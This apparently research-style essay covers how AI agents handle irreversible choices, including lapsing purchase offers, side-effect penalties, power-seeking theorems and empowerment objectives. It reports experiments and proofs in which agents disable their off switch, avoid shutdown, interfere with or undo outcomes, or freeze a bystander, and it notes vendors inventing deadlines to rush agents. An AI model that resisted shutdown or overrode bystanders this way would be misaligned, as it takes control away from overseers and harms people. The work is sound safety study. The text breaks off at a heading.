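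The average is $20 million either way, so an agent that goes by expected value would do the same in both cases. But an insurer that covers all the companies, or a regulator responsible for the whole industry, would care a great deal about the difference. Because the agents share their mistakes, one engineer who tests the product can answer for all 1,000 of them, and the engineer's time costs almost nothing per contract. The companies still risk losing the offers while they wait, and that loss doesn't shrink as the number of copies grows.

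#### Invented deadlines

A vendor may also invent a deadline so that the agent won't have time to ask. The constitution forbids Claude from ever using false urgency to manipulate users, and warns that other people may deceive Claude to trigger a harmful action. The purchasing agent therefore has to consider whether the deadline is real and why the vendor is mentioning it.

Suppose vendors with a bad product announce a same-day deadline half the time, because they don't want anyone to check, while vendors with a good product do so only a fifth of the time. Before the announcement, the contract has a 60% chance of being good. Afterwards, the chance is

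(0.6 × 0.2)/(0.6 × 0.2 + 0.4 × 0.5) = 0.375.

Signing is now worth −25. Because of the announcement, the agent should either ask about or refuse a contract that was previously worth signing, even if the deadline is genuine.

An agent's policy also affects how many vendors tell it that an offer is about to lapse. Askell and Carlsmith suggest that Claude imagine the same message arriving from 1,000 different people and choose the best response to all of them. For a purchasing agent, the senders would be all the vendors who might claim that an offer closes tonight. If the agent is known to sign under pressure, more vendors will make the claim, and more of the claims will be false. If it always asks a person first, a vendor with a good product has a reason to keep the offer open until the person answers, since it would otherwise lose the sale.

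In the second case, the agent's refusal to be rushed raises *q*, so the agent may lose fewer good offers than the single-contract calculation suggests. This works only when the vendor controls the deadline. If another buyer is about to take the last licence, or attackers are already exploiting a flaw in the server, the agent's reputation for patience won't delay them.

### Ways to avoid losing the offer

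The company can sometimes avoid both losing the offer and letting the agent act unchecked. It can answer some questions before the offer appears, pay to keep the offer open, or limit what the agent can lose.

Prior authorisation means that a person decides in advance what the agent may do without asking. Claude Code partly works this way. According to Anthropic, by default it can read files without approval but must ask before changing code or systems, and users can give it lasting permission for routine tasks they trust it with. A company might similarly let its purchasing agent sign any contract that it can cancel for a fee of 10 or less. Signing such a contract at once is worth 56 on average, compared with 60 for asking and getting a perfect answer in time, so the company loses very little by not being asked.

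The disadvantage is that the person gives permission without seeing the particular case. A manager who approves "data services under $100,000" may have been thinking of a well-known supplier, not a company that started last month. Narrow permissions avoid such surprises but leave the agent without authority when something unexpected comes up. It probably makes sense to start with narrow permissions and widen them as the agent's record improves, much as the agents in the mentor models ask less often once they have seen enough similar cases.

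A reversible hold, such as a refundable reservation or a small deposit, gives the person time to answer. If a hold guarantees that the offer stays open, it raises the value of asking from 60*q* to 60. Without a hold, the company would get the larger of 20 from signing and 60*q* from asking, so it should pay at most 40 for the hold if *q* is 1/3 or less, and at most 60(1 − *q*) above that. For an offer with an even chance of surviving, the limit is 30, or 25 if the person is right only 90% of the time.

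The agent will often need to place a hold faster than a person could approve it, so the company has to authorise these payments in advance too. The terms also need checking, because a deposit that commits the company to buy unless it cancels within a day is really a purchase. If the manager is away for a week, the company may end up with a contract that nobody approved.

Spending limits instead allow some mistakes but keep them small. A limit of $5,000 per purchase doesn't achieve this if the agent can make 200 purchases in an afternoon, for a total of $1 million. The company should therefore limit total spending per day or month across all copies of the agent. It should also base the limit on how much it could lose on a contract, since a cheap service that handles customer data can cause losses far above its price.

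These measures can also help with decisions other than purchases. Engineers who run servers could agree in advance that the agent may install an urgent security fix at night if it has tested the fix on a copy of the system and kept the old version ready to restore. They could exclude servers that run hospital equipment and, for those, keep an engineer on call who could answer the agent within minutes.

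## Penalties for closing off options

A spending limit or a rule about when to ask works only if someone has thought of the danger beforehand, and designers often miss something. In a standard example, a robot has to carry a box across a room as quickly as possible, and nobody has told it to avoid the vase in its path. In the late 2010s, researchers looked for a general penalty that would protect the vase and everything else the designer forgot to mention. One idea was to deduct points whenever the agent closed off options, leaving it able to reach fewer states of the world or achieve fewer goals.

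Penalties for closing off options build the first kind of caution, a higher bar for irreversible steps, into the agent's goals. The agent doesn't need to work out what it might learn later. But the designer has to decide what to compare the remaining options with, and that choice determines whether the agent is penalized when an option it declined disappears.

### Three ways to measure the loss

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, give the agent a total score at each step of

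task reward − λ × *d*(*s*; *s*′).

Here *s* is the current state of the world and *s*′ is the baseline state with which the penalty compares it. The function *d* measures how far *s* falls short of *s*′, and λ sets how heavily the penalty counts. A penalty is more flexible than a ban. An agent that has to make an omelette will still break eggs if the reward is large enough, but it won't break the vase to save a few seconds.

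The simplest choice of *d* is the difficulty of getting back to the baseline. Let *R*(*x*; *y*) be the reachability of state *y* from state *x*, defined as the highest average value of γ<sup>*N*</sup> the agent can achieve, where *N* is the number of steps from *x* to *y*. If γ is slightly below 1, distant states count as less reachable. If γ = 1, reachability is the chance of ever getting there. The unreachability penalty is then 1 − *R*(*s*; *s*′).

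This penalty hits its maximum as soon as the agent does anything irreversible, so breaking a hundred vases costs no more than breaking one. Krakovna and colleagues therefore proposed relative reachability, which looks at every state *x* the agent might want to reach:

*d*<sub>RR</sub>(*s*; *s*′) = average over all *x* of max(*R*(*s*′; *x*) − *R*(*s*; *x*), 0).

Each term measures how much harder *x* is to reach now than it would be from the baseline. States that are easier to reach count as zero.

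Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, replaced the list of states with a list of other goals. Their method, attainable utility preservation, uses the quantity *Q*<sub>*i*</sub>(*s*, *a*), which is the most the agent could expect to score on goal *i* if it took action *a* now and then pursued only that goal. With ∅ standing for doing nothing, the agent's score for an action is

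*R*(*s*, *a*) − λ × Σ|*Q*<sub>*i*</sub>(*s*, *a*) − *Q*<sub>*i*</sub>(*s*, ∅)| / Σ*Q*<sub>*i*</sub>(*s*, ∅),

where *R*(*s*, *a*) is now the ordinary task reward. Suppose there are three extra goals, on which the agent could score 10, 6 and 4 after doing nothing, and 10, 3 and 6 after some action. The changes add up to 5, the scores after doing nothing add up to 20, and with λ = 0.67 the action costs about 0.17. The third goal became *easier*, but the change still counts.

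The extra goals don't have to include the one the designer should have specified. Broken factory equipment makes many goals harder to achieve, so an agent that protects its ability to pursue a varied list of goals will often protect its ability to pursue the right one by accident. In the small test worlds that Turner and colleagues used, five randomly generated goals were enough.

The third proposal turns the penalty into a reward. In *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020), the agent expects that someone may give it another task in the same place once it has finished, so it earns extra for being in a good position to start:

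extra reward = λ × *D*(*s*) × Σ *F*(*i*) × *V*<sub>*i*</sub>(*s*).

*F*(*i*) is the probability that the next task is to reach state *i*, and the paper gives every state the same probability. *V*<sub>*i*</sub>(*s*) is the average of γ<sup>*N*</sup>, where *N* is the number of steps from *s* to *i*. *D*(*s*) is 1 if the current task has ended and 1 − γ otherwise, which treats 1 − γ as the chance that the task ends at each step.

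### The sushi and the vase

Each of these measures needs a baseline. The three main candidates are:

- the starting state, which is the world as it was when the agent began;
- inaction, which is the world as it would be now if the agent had done nothing since it began;
- stepwise inaction, which is the world as it would be if the agent had done nothing instead of its latest action.

Krakovna and colleagues compared them in gridworlds, simple computer environments in which an agent moves from square to square. In one called Sushi, a conveyor belt carries a dish towards a hungry customer, who eats it when it reaches the end. The agent has to reach a goal square, which it can do just as fast whether or not it knocks the dish off the belt on the way.

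When the baseline is the starting state, the agent knocks the dish off to stop the customer from eating the sushi. Eating it would put every state that contains the dish out of reach, and the agent would incur the penalty for this even though the customer did the eating. This is interference, meaning that the agent prevents a change it did not cause and that its task does not require it to prevent.

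The inaction baseline removes this motive, because the customer would have eaten the sushi anyway. But it creates a different problem in Vase, where the belt carries a vase that will fall off the end and break. The agent earns a reward of 50 for taking the vase off the belt, then puts it back so that it breaks. The vase is broken in the baseline, so the agent loses points at every step while the vase is intact. Undoing an earlier effect to bring the world closer to the baseline is called offsetting.

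Stepwise inaction, which Turner and colleagues introduced, avoids both problems. The customer eats the sushi whether or not the agent does anything at that step, so the agent gains nothing by interfering. In Vase, the agent gets a single penalty for moving the vase, at the same time as the reward. After that, the vase stays safe if the agent does nothing, so putting it back on the belt would count as a new change and bring another penalty.

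The penalty also has to cover delayed effects. Otherwise, the agent could put a vase on a conveyor belt that will later break it and avoid the penalty because the vase is still intact at the time. The usual solution is to run two simulations in which the agent does nothing further, one starting from the result of its action and the other from the baseline, and compare them.

The table shows which tests each combination failed. It includes Box, in which the agent must push a box out of its way and can either jam it permanently in a corner or take a slightly longer route that leaves it movable. "Discounted" means γ was below 1.

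| Measure | Starting state | Inaction | Stepwise inaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unreachability, discounted | Box | Vase, Box | Box |
| Unreachability, undiscounted | Box | Box | Box |
| Relative reachability, discounted | Sushi | Vase | none |
| Relative reachability, undiscounted, counting losses only | Sushi | none | none |
| Relative reachability, undiscounted, counting any change | Sushi | Vase | none |
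| Attainable utility, discounted, counting losses only | Sushi | Vase, in some runs | none |
| Attainable utility, discounted, counting any change | Sushi | Vase | none |

With the starting-state baseline, unreachability passes Sushi only because its penalty doesn't affect what the agent does. The agent can never restore the exact starting state, so the penalty is always at its maximum. In Box, the penalty is therefore equally large for both ways of moving the box, and the agent takes the short route into the corner.

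Turner and colleagues ran a similar comparison in five test worlds. Only the full version of their method, which uses the stepwise baseline and penalizes any change, got the best result in all five. With the starting-state baseline, the agent blocked a pallet that was on its way to a person, and with the inaction baseline, it rescued a vase and then put it back.

The future-tasks reward has the same weakness in Sushi if it has no baseline, because the uneaten dish might be useful for a later task. In the 2020 experiments, the agent interfered in every episode, even though it had to take a longer path to do so. Krakovna and colleagues fixed this with an imaginary second agent, which starts each future task from the baseline state *s*′. The real agent earns its reward only when both have arrived, so the value of a future task becomes the average of

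γ<sup>max(*N*, *N*′)</sup>,

where *N*′ is the number of steps the second agent needs. With γ = 0.9, a task that takes the real agent two steps and the other agent five is worth 0.9<sup>5</sup>, or 0.59, instead of 0.81. If the second agent can never complete the task, it is worth nothing. With this change, the agent left the sushi alone. In a world without chance events, the revised reward gives the agent the same incentives as relative reachability.

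### What a lapsing offer costs

Under that last formula, the real agent earns nothing for keeping an option that would disappear by default, because the second agent can't reach it. Krakovna and colleagues prove more generally that, in a world without chance events, no course of action earns more of the extra reward than following the baseline. So when the baseline is doing nothing, the extra reward never gives the real agent a reason to take an option before it disappears.

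In the software contract example, the penalty depends heavily on the baseline. Suppose the offer closes tonight and only three states matter: the offer is open, the company has the contract, or it has neither. At the start, the agent can reach all three. The table gives the average penalty for each move when γ = 1 and attainable utility uses three extra goals, one for reaching each state.

| Baseline and measure | Decline | Sign, non-refundable | Sign, free to cancel |
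|---|---|---|---|
| Starting state, either measure | 2/3 | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| Inaction, relative reachability | 0 | 1/3 | 0 |
| Inaction, attainable utility | 0 | 2/3 | 1/3 |

With the starting-state baseline, declining and signing a non-refundable contract receive the same penalty. Both end the open offer, and each rules out one other option, since an agent that declines can no longer have the contract and one that signs can no longer go without it. This matches the earlier finding that both moves can be irreversible. The baseline has the same drawback here as in Sushi. If the contract is free to cancel, signing is penalized less than declining, so the agent has a reason to sign every such offer that is about to close, whether or not the company needs the service.

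With the inaction baseline, declining carries no penalty. Stepwise inaction gives the same figures here because there is only one decision. The agent still loses the contract permanently, but it would also have lost it by doing nothing, so neither measure counts the loss. The penalty alone therefore always favours declining, and only the task reward can favour signing.

Relative reachability penalizes signing a non-refundable contract somewhat less if the offer would otherwise have lapsed. If the offer would have stayed open, signing closes off two states that doing nothing would have kept reachable, and the penalty is 2/3. If the offer would have lapsed, one of those states would have been lost anyway, so the penalty is 1/3. If the offer stays open with probability *q*, the average penalty is (1 + *q*)/3.

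The margin from option-value theory falls faster. With the compatibility report on its way, signing made sense only if the NPV exceeded 60*q*. Suppose instead that the agent's caution comes from the penalty, and that the designer sets λ at 90 so that the two margins are equal for an offer that stays open.

| Survival probability *q* | Margin from option value | Margin from the penalty |
|---|---|---|
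| 1 | 60 | 60 |
| 0.5 | 30 | 45 |
| 0 | 0 | 30 |

An agent with this penalty would turn down the original contract, worth 20 on average, on the evening the offer closes. If a designer chose λ by watching the agent handle offers that stay open, the agent would be far too cautious about offers that expire.

The remaining margin of 30 may be defensible because the penalty is there in case the designer left something out of the task reward, and a deadline doesn't correct that omission. Turner and colleagues describe λ as roughly expressing how wrong the designer thinks the reward might be.

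But if the reward may be wrong, the company might have needed the contract that the agent lets go, for reasons nobody wrote down. The argument for protecting many goals at once applies to that loss too. The inaction baseline excludes it to stop the agent from interfering, so the penalty protects against losing options through the agent's actions but not through its inaction.

Krakovna, posting as Vika (2020), argues in *Tradeoff between desirable properties for baseline choices in impact measures* that an impact measure's baseline describes what happens by default, not what *should* happen, and that its purpose is to filter out effects the agent didn't cause. When a commenter asked about letting someone die through inaction, the reply was that the death would not be part of the agent's impact if the person would also have died had the agent never been deployed.

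This is a reasonable way to define side effects, especially for a robot that is just passing a sushi restaurant. It fits a purchasing agent less well, because the company deployed the agent to catch offers before they lapse. The task reward can correct for this if it includes the contract's value, but the penalty won't protect any benefit the designer forgot to include.

When *q* is between 0 and 1, the formula above averages over the two possibilities, but Krakovna and colleagues would prefer to compare the agent's effects with what would actually have happened on that occasion. In their example, a person who enters a room knocks over a vase 10% of the time. The agent should let the person break the vase on those occasions and avoid breaking it itself on the others. They say it is unclear how to do this outside a simulation. A purchasing agent that has signed a contract, for instance, will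 rarely find out whether the offer would have survived.

### Saving something that is about to vanish

Taking the vase off the belt preserves an option that was about to disappear. Undiscounted relative reachability gives no penalty for this, because the agent can still put the vase back on the belt and let it break, so it can reach every state reachable from the baseline. Likewise, the table shows no penalty for signing a contract that the company is free to cancel. A discounted version gives a small penalty, because the state with the broken vase is now a few steps further away. With the inaction baseline, this penalty is enough to make the agent put the vase back on the belt.

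Attainable utility penalises the rescue because the agent can now achieve goals that involve an intact vase. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that it seems odd to penalise an agent for gaining abilities, but they do it to discourage the agent from disabling its off switch. Suppose an agent predicts that its designers will shut it down unless it intervenes. Shutdown would remove all of its options, so disabling the switch would preserve them. A measure that counts only losses would not penalise the agent for doing this.

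The experiments support this reasoning. In Turner and colleagues' test, agents with loss-only penalties disabled the switch, while agents using the full method left it alone. Krakovna and colleagues found the same pattern with the inaction baseline. With both relative reachability and attainable utility, the agent disabled the switch when the penalty counted only losses, but not when it counted all changes.

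So a designer has to choose between penalizing harmless rescues and allowing harmful ones. Penalizing every gain also discourages useful side effects. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, give the example of an agent that finds a free way to capture carbon dioxide while doing its job. The agent should use it, but the penalty would discourage it from doing so.

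*Low-impact agency* (Naiff and Goel, 2023) reviews work showing that an agent may be able to avoid a penalty on its own gains in ability by building a second, independent agent and letting that one gain the abilities instead. A penalty on losses doesn't have this loophole. The designer of a purchasing agent may find it simpler to penalise only losses and protect the off switch with a separate rule.

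### When doing nothing is not safe

Krakovna and colleagues point out a problem with their own baseline. If an agent driving along a winding road does nothing, the car crashes. Spilling coffee in the car is no loss compared with a crash, so it incurs no penalty. Much worse side effects would also incur no penalty, as long as the crash would have caused them too.

The stepwise baseline has a related weakness. Suppose an agent has to go to a shop, and leaving the front door open will let the wind knock over a vase. The agent receives a penalty for the future breakage when it opens the door. Once the door is open, the vase will break by default, so the agent gains nothing by closing the door. In another example from Vika's post, a car accelerates towards a red light where a pedestrian is crossing. The agent receives a penalty for the predicted collision when it speeds up. The penalty is the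 same whether or not it later brakes, because by then saving the pedestrian counts as a departure from the default.

Vika therefore recommends returning to the inaction baseline, which gives the agent a reason to close the door and to brake. To stop it from putting rescued vases back on the belt, the task should reward the agent for every moment the vase is safe, not just for moving it. If that isn't possible, the baseline could restart from the current state whenever the agent earns a reward.

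Lindner and colleagues doubt that rewarding the agent for the finished state solves the problem. The rewards might be large enough to make the agent ignore other side effects, some tasks have no clear finished state, and an agent that keeps receiving rewards after it finishes has a reason to avoid being switched off. This approach also wouldn't count a lapsed offer as a loss unless the task reward already included the contract's value.

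A more direct solution is to compare the agent's behavior with a better default than doing nothing. For the car, Krakovna and colleagues suggest following the road. Lindner and colleagues suggest a policy that experts know to be safe, though they warn that writing one takes time and isn't always feasible. In the comments on Vika's post, Turner proposes training a simple policy that captures what normally happens.

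This would help the agent that maintains a company's server. If the default is to do nothing, the agent isn't penalised for leaving a security flaw open, because any theft that follows would have happened anyway. If the default is to install tested fixes during the maintenance window, leaving the flaw open departs from the default, and the agent is penalised for whatever the company loses as a result. A company could also make renewal the default for software its staff use every day, so that letting a licence expire would count as a loss.

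The disadvantage of an active default is that the designer has to decide which options it should preserve, which is the kind of work the penalty was supposed to avoid. A default of "sign whatever is on offer" would penalize the purchasing agent for refusing bad contracts. Active defaults probably make sense only for things the company already has and depends on, with new offers left to the task reward.

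### Penalties for language-model agents

The agents in these early experiments learned by trial and error in worlds small enough for a computer to track how to get from each state to the others. Krakovna and colleagues said that computing relative reachability exactly was impractical in more complex worlds. An agent built on a language model can send emails or change databases, and nobody can list every state that might result.

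Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, adapt attainable utility preservation to such agents. Several overseers, which can be smaller language models, each give every possible action *a* a score *q*<sub>*i*</sub>(*a*). (These scores have nothing to do with the survival probability.) The agent then chooses the action with the highest value of

*U*(*a*) − λ × Σ|*q*<sub>*i*</sub>(*a*) − *q*<sub>*i*</sub>(*a*<sub>0</sub>)|,

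where *U* is the agent's own rating and *a*<sub>0</sub> is a conservative default, such as deferring or doing nothing. The method also adjusts λ as it goes. After each decision, λ changes by η × (loss − α), where α is the rate of bad outcomes that the designer will accept and η controls the speed of adjustment. Bad outcomes therefore make the agent more cautious, and good ones gradually relax it.

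Overman and Bayati tested this on text adventure games in which players can get ahead by lying, stealing or hurting people. In one game, an unrestricted agent committed avoidable violations at a rate of 21.5% and earned an average reward of 54. With a target rate of 10%, the rate fell to 10.9% and the reward to 49. An agent that always took the least harmful action earned 35.

The method's guarantee assumes that the default never causes a loss. The games had no way to do nothing, so the default was whichever available action broke the fewest ethical rules. The agent lost points only for violations beyond that minimum, so by definition the default caused no loss. This is a sensible way to handle situations where every choice does some harm.

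For a purchasing agent whose default is to decline, the assumption means that a declined contract always counts as a loss of zero, even if the offer then disappears. Suppose the designer is willing to let the agent sign a bad contract on 10% of decisions, and the overseers can't tell good contracts from bad. Since 40% of the contracts are bad, the agent would sign about a quarter of all contracts and give up an average of 20 on each of the others. It would do this even if every offer closed the same evening.

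*The Helpful Agent Problem* (2026) found a similar drawback in an experiment where language-model agents did favours for each other, some of which could harm a team that wasn't there. A penalty on harmful favours cut the rate of harm among risky favours from 43.9% to 24.1%, but it also cut the share of favours that agents granted from 77.5% to 70.5%, so some of the improvement came from helping less. Telling agents about the downstream errors they had caused seemed to help them keep granting favours while finding safer ways to do them.

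*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) uses a different baseline. It ranks five objectives, with deferring to people first, keeping the off switch working second, and a version of attainable utility preservation fourth. Its "inaction" is an imaginary action that leaves the world exactly as it is, so the penalty compares the agent's beliefs after a step with its beliefs before it. If one of the extra goals were for the company to be able to buy the service, letting the offer lapse would count as a change.

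In the comments on Vika's post, Turner says that comparing with the current state is appealing but gives an agent strong reasons to avoid shutdown. Nayebi's ranking addresses this by putting deference above the penalty. But that also means the agent would wait for a person's answer even while an offer lapsed.

#### Sorting actions by whether they can be undone

According to *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026), research on language-model agents has mostly dealt with irreversible actions during testing, for example by checking whether a model recognises a risky step. Some newer systems check each action before the agent takes it. *POLAR* (2026) scores a planned action by whether another action could reverse it or make up for it. An action that permanently uses something up gets a score of zero.

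Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, sort actions into five classes by how reversible they are, and cite relative reachability as a forerunner. Their system asks a person for approval instead of subtracting points. By default it asks about the three least reversible classes, and it puts any action it doesn't recognise in the least reversible one. On records of 1,209 ordinary agent runs, it would have asked about 1.6 times per run. Lindner and colleagues had similarly suggested in 2021 that a high penalty could serve as a signal to consult the designer.

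*Revisable by Design* (2026) classifies actions by how reversible they are to work out what happens when a user changes the instructions partway through a task. An action that changed nothing needs no undoing, and a reversible one usually takes little effort to undo. If the agent has already done something it can only partly make up for, some loss is unavoidable, however well it plans. After a fully irreversible action, it may be unable to follow the new instructions at all.

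All of these systems classify an agent's actions, and letting an offer lapse isn't an action. Suppose the purchasing agent spends the evening reading product reviews while a good offer expires. Each step is harmless and reversible, so none would trigger an approval request. If the manager tells the agent the next morning to accept the offer, it no longer can, just as if it had done something irreversible.

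A company could close this gap by keeping a list of offers and licences with expiry dates and treating each expiry as an action by the agent. Letting an important licence lapse would then need the same approval as cancelling it.

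## Whose options should be kept open

A list of expiry dates would stop the purchasing agent from losing options without noticing, but somebody still has to decide whose options it should protect. Keeping an option open for one person can close one for another. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (Yang, Cakmak and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a manager's scheduling assistant that keeps reserving scarce meeting rooms. The manager can then meet at almost any time, while the rest of the team struggles to find a room. An agent might also keep options open for its own use, whether or not this helps anybody else.

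### An agent that keeps its own options

Like an agent penalised against its starting state, an agent that valued its own future choices would sign any contract it could cancel for free if the offer was about to close, even if the company had no use for the service. If the offer was going to stay open and the contract was non-refundable, it would wait. An agent that seems patient when offers last may therefore accumulate contracts when offers lapse, as long as it can cancel them.

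Many goals would give an agent this habit. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, prove that in many environments, keeping options open is the best policy for most of the goals an agent could have. Their environments have a finite number of states, and the agent earns a reward in each state it visits. They define the agent's power in a state *s* as

[(1 − γ)/γ] × average over goals of [*V*\*(*s*) − *R*(*s*)].

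*V*\*(*s*) is the most reward the agent could collect from *s* onwards, with each step counting for a fraction γ of the one before. The formula subtracts *R*(*s*), the reward for already being in *s*, because the agent can no longer affect it. The factor in front turns the total into an average per step. Suppose each state's reward is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, and γ is close to 1. An agent stuck in one state has a power of 1/2, one that can settle in either of two states has about 2/3, and one that can settle in any of three has about 3/4.

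Turner and colleagues work out what holds for "most" goals by rearranging the rewards among the states. Suppose an agent can go left to state A, or go right and then choose between B and C. Rewards of 10, 5 and 0 can be assigned to the three states in six ways. In four of them the best state is B or C, so going right is best for four of the six goals. The general proof applies whenever the options after one action include a copy of the options after another, with the states relabelled.

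The same counting applies to shutdown. If an agent could settle in any of 100 states and one of them is shutdown, then shutdown has the highest reward in only one in 100 rearrangements of the rewards (assuming no ties). An agent that maximizes its long-run average reward would avoid shutdown in the rest.

These proofs assume that the agent plans perfectly and sees the whole state of its environment. Turner and Tadepalli's *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* extends the argument to agents that do neither. The proofs also assume that every rearrangement of the rewards counts equally, which is more doubtful. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that designers usually try to specify a good reward, so some arrangements are much more likely than others.

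### How far the argument goes

In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) makes a similar argument with weaker assumptions. The agent moves through a decision tree like the one for the software contract and maximises expected utility, which depends only on the final outcome. All we know about its goals is that it doesn't value every outcome equally, so Tarsney draws its utilities at random, without favouring any outcome or ruling out any pattern of values.

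In this model, power is the range of outcomes, and of gambles over outcomes, that the agent can bring about. If one branch offers everything another does and more, a random agent is more likely to choose it. With the cancellable contract, half of all random agents would rather have the service, so they sign. The other half would rather not have it, but they can sign and then cancel, so they don't mind whether they sign. If they decide by tossing a coin, 75% of all random agents sign.

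Tarsney also proves that power doesn't determine every choice. Suppose there are four possible outcomes and an agent must choose between two abilities. The first lets it rule out any one outcome, leaving the other three equally likely. The second lets it raise the chance of any one outcome to 1/2, leaving the others at 1/6 each. An agent that likes three of the outcomes should choose the first ability and rule out the fourth, because it is then certain to get an outcome it likes, compared with a 5/6 chance under the second. An agent that likes only one outcome should choose the second ability, which gives it a 1/2 chance of that outcome instead of 1/3. So neither ability gives more power in a sense that would let us predict the choice without knowing something about the agent's goals.

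Most real choices are like this, because each action closes off options that another would leave open. Tarsney therefore expects the argument to predict fairly little about agents in a world with many strong competitors. The argument predicts more about an agent that could gain nearly absolute power, since such power would let the agent achieve almost any goal.

*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026) criticises the inference that an agent will do something because it would be useful to the agent. Money would help Thorstad achieve many goals, but Thorstad wouldn't rob a bank to get it, even with no risk of being caught, because other people's welfare matters too. An argument for catastrophic risk from AI needs a still stronger claim, that many agents would seek enough power to disempower humanity permanently.

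| Claim | Turner and colleagues | Tarsney | Thorstad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power would help agents with most goals | Prove a version of it | Accepts it, but many choices can't be ranked by power | Does not contest it |
| Agents will therefore tend to seek power | Prove it for perfect planners in some choices, including shutdown | Accepts it for agents whose goals we know nothing about | Replies that it doesn't follow, since agents have several goals |
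| They will seek enough to disempower humanity | Conjecture that they would take resources at others' expense | Leaves it open | Finds the leading arguments for it inadequate |

Thorstad also objects to counting rearranged goals. Someone who values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100 could not easily have had those values the other way round. Adding blackmail and murder to the options creates many more arrangements that favour crime, but hardly makes this person more likely to commit a crime. Similarly, developers don't choose an agent's goals at random when they train it.

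This seems right, so the proofs don't show how likely a trained agent is to resist shutdown. But Thorstad's evidence that training works is weak. It includes asking GPT-4o, a model from 2024, whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up cancer research. The model refused, but a model's answers in a chat are a poor guide to what it would do as an agent. The case of the cancellable contract also doesn't depend on counting goals. Signing offers everything that declining does, so unless the designer gives the agent some reason *not* to sign, nothing stops it from collecting contracts that nobody wants.

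### Measuring what a person can do

A designer could instead tell the agent to protect people's options. The usual measure of these is empowerment, which Alexander Klyubin, Daniel Polani and Chrystopher Nehaniv introduced in 2005. It is the largest amount of information, in bits, that a person's actions can carry about the state of the world some steps later. If nothing happens by chance, this is the base-2 logarithm of the number of states the person can reach in those steps. Someone who can reach two rooms has 1 bit, and someone who can reach eight has 3. Empowerment doesn't depend on how pleasant the rooms are, so a person whose every action leads to the same pleasant room has 0 bits.

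An assistant can increase a person's empowerment without guessing what the person wants. In *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (2025), a coding assistant learns to write only text that another model can readily predict. It fills in the routine code and leaves the design decisions to the programmer.

Yang and colleagues tested what this kind of help does to other people. They generated 400 layouts of a 5×5 grid containing walls, boxes and three simulated agents. A user and a bystander each try to reach a goal square, which moves whenever they get there. An assistant can move boxes out of the way. Yang and colleagues trained the assistant either to raise the user's empowerment or to infer the user's goal and help with it. Neither method took the bystander into account.

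They then compared the bystander's empowerment with what it would have been if the assistant had acted at random. Each row of the table covers 100 layouts and shows how often the bystander had less empowerment with the trained assistant than with the random one.

| What the assistant could do | Trained to raise the user's empowerment | Trained to infer the user's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push boxes next to it | 43% | 49% |
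| Push or pull boxes next to it | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box, or freeze the bystander for three steps | 27% | 96% |

In one layout, the assistant moved onto the bystander's goal square and stayed there. In another, it repeatedly froze the bystander whenever the user was nearby. In a third, the bystander started in a corner behind a box, and the assistant left the box there because moving it would not have helped the user.

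The last case counts as a loss only because the baseline is a random assistant, which would sometimes have moved the box by accident. If the baseline were an assistant that did nothing, leaving the bystander trapped would not count as a loss, just as letting an offer lapse did not under the inaction baseline. The random baseline may also make the 27% look better than it is, since a random assistant that can freeze the bystander will sometimes do so.

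Yang and colleagues also trained an assistant on the sum of the user's and the bystander's empowerment. In 106 layouts where the original assistant had harmed the bystander, the new one raised the bystander's empowerment in 52% and made no significant difference in the rest. But the user reached fewer goals. Someone has to decide how much of the user's success to give up for the bystander, and weighting their empowerment equally is only one option.

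### Two doors

Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, propose weights that favour whoever has the fewest options. Their agent lists many goals that a person might have and estimates *C*<sub>*g*</sub>, the chance that the person would achieve goal *g*, reduced for any delay. The person's power is

*I* = log<sub>2</sub> Σ *C*<sub>*g*</sub>².

Squaring gives more credit for reliable options. Four goals that the person could each achieve half the time add up to 4 × 0.25 = 1, the same as one certain goal. The agent then combines everyone's power into

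*P* = −log<sub>2</sub> Σ 2<sup>−ξ*I*</sup>,

where a larger ξ gives more protection to the people with the least power.

Suppose Ana can reach two rooms, and one of them is about to lock for good. The agent can keep it open only by using a circuit that also runs the doors in Ben's wing, and doing so would permanently cut the number of rooms Ben can reach from eight to four. Each room is one goal, and both people are certain to be able to reach any room open to them.

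| | Agent acts | Agent does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Rooms Ana can reach | 2 | 1 |
| Rooms Ben can reach | 4 | 8 |
| Total rooms | 6 | 9 |
| Total bits | 3 | 3 |
| *P*, with ξ = 1 | 0.42 | −0.17 |

Counting rooms favours doing nothing, and adding up the bits gives a tie. Heitzig and Potham's formula favours acting, because Ana would otherwise have no choice left. Under this formula with ξ = 2, no gain to three other people with two options each could make up for taking away Ana's second room.

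The answer also depends on the probability *q* that Ana's door would stay open by itself. If we set the formula's other parameters to 1, the agent should act when *q* is below 0.75. If Ben had only two rooms and would lose one of them, the agent should leave the doors alone at any *q* above zero.

The formula gives equal weight to a door the agent closes and a door it lets close. A penalty on side effects with an inaction baseline would count only Ben's loss. Equal weight seems fairer to Ana, who is locked out either way. But the agent will often be surer of what it takes from Ben than of what Ana would lose without its help, and Ben may have made plans that depend on his rooms.

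Heitzig and Potham don't want the agent to follow the formula rigidly, because the formula may miss something important about power. Their agent therefore chooses actions at random, with better-scoring ones more likely. If the setting that controls how strongly it favors those actions is low, it would save Ana's door only 60% of the time. With the setting five times as high, it would do so 88% of the time. When the door is about to lock for good, a failure to save it can't be undone.

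An agent that protects people's options can end up giving up its own. Heitzig and Potham show that, in a simple model, their agent would commit in advance to a course of action because people can plan better around an agent they can predict. In another model, though, the agent usually lets a person pause it but disables the button that would destroy it, since the person would permanently lose its help. So an agent might resist shutdown even if it doesn't value its own options. A designer who gave an agent the objective of protecting people's options would still need a separate rule to protect the off switch.

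### Is it enough to count?

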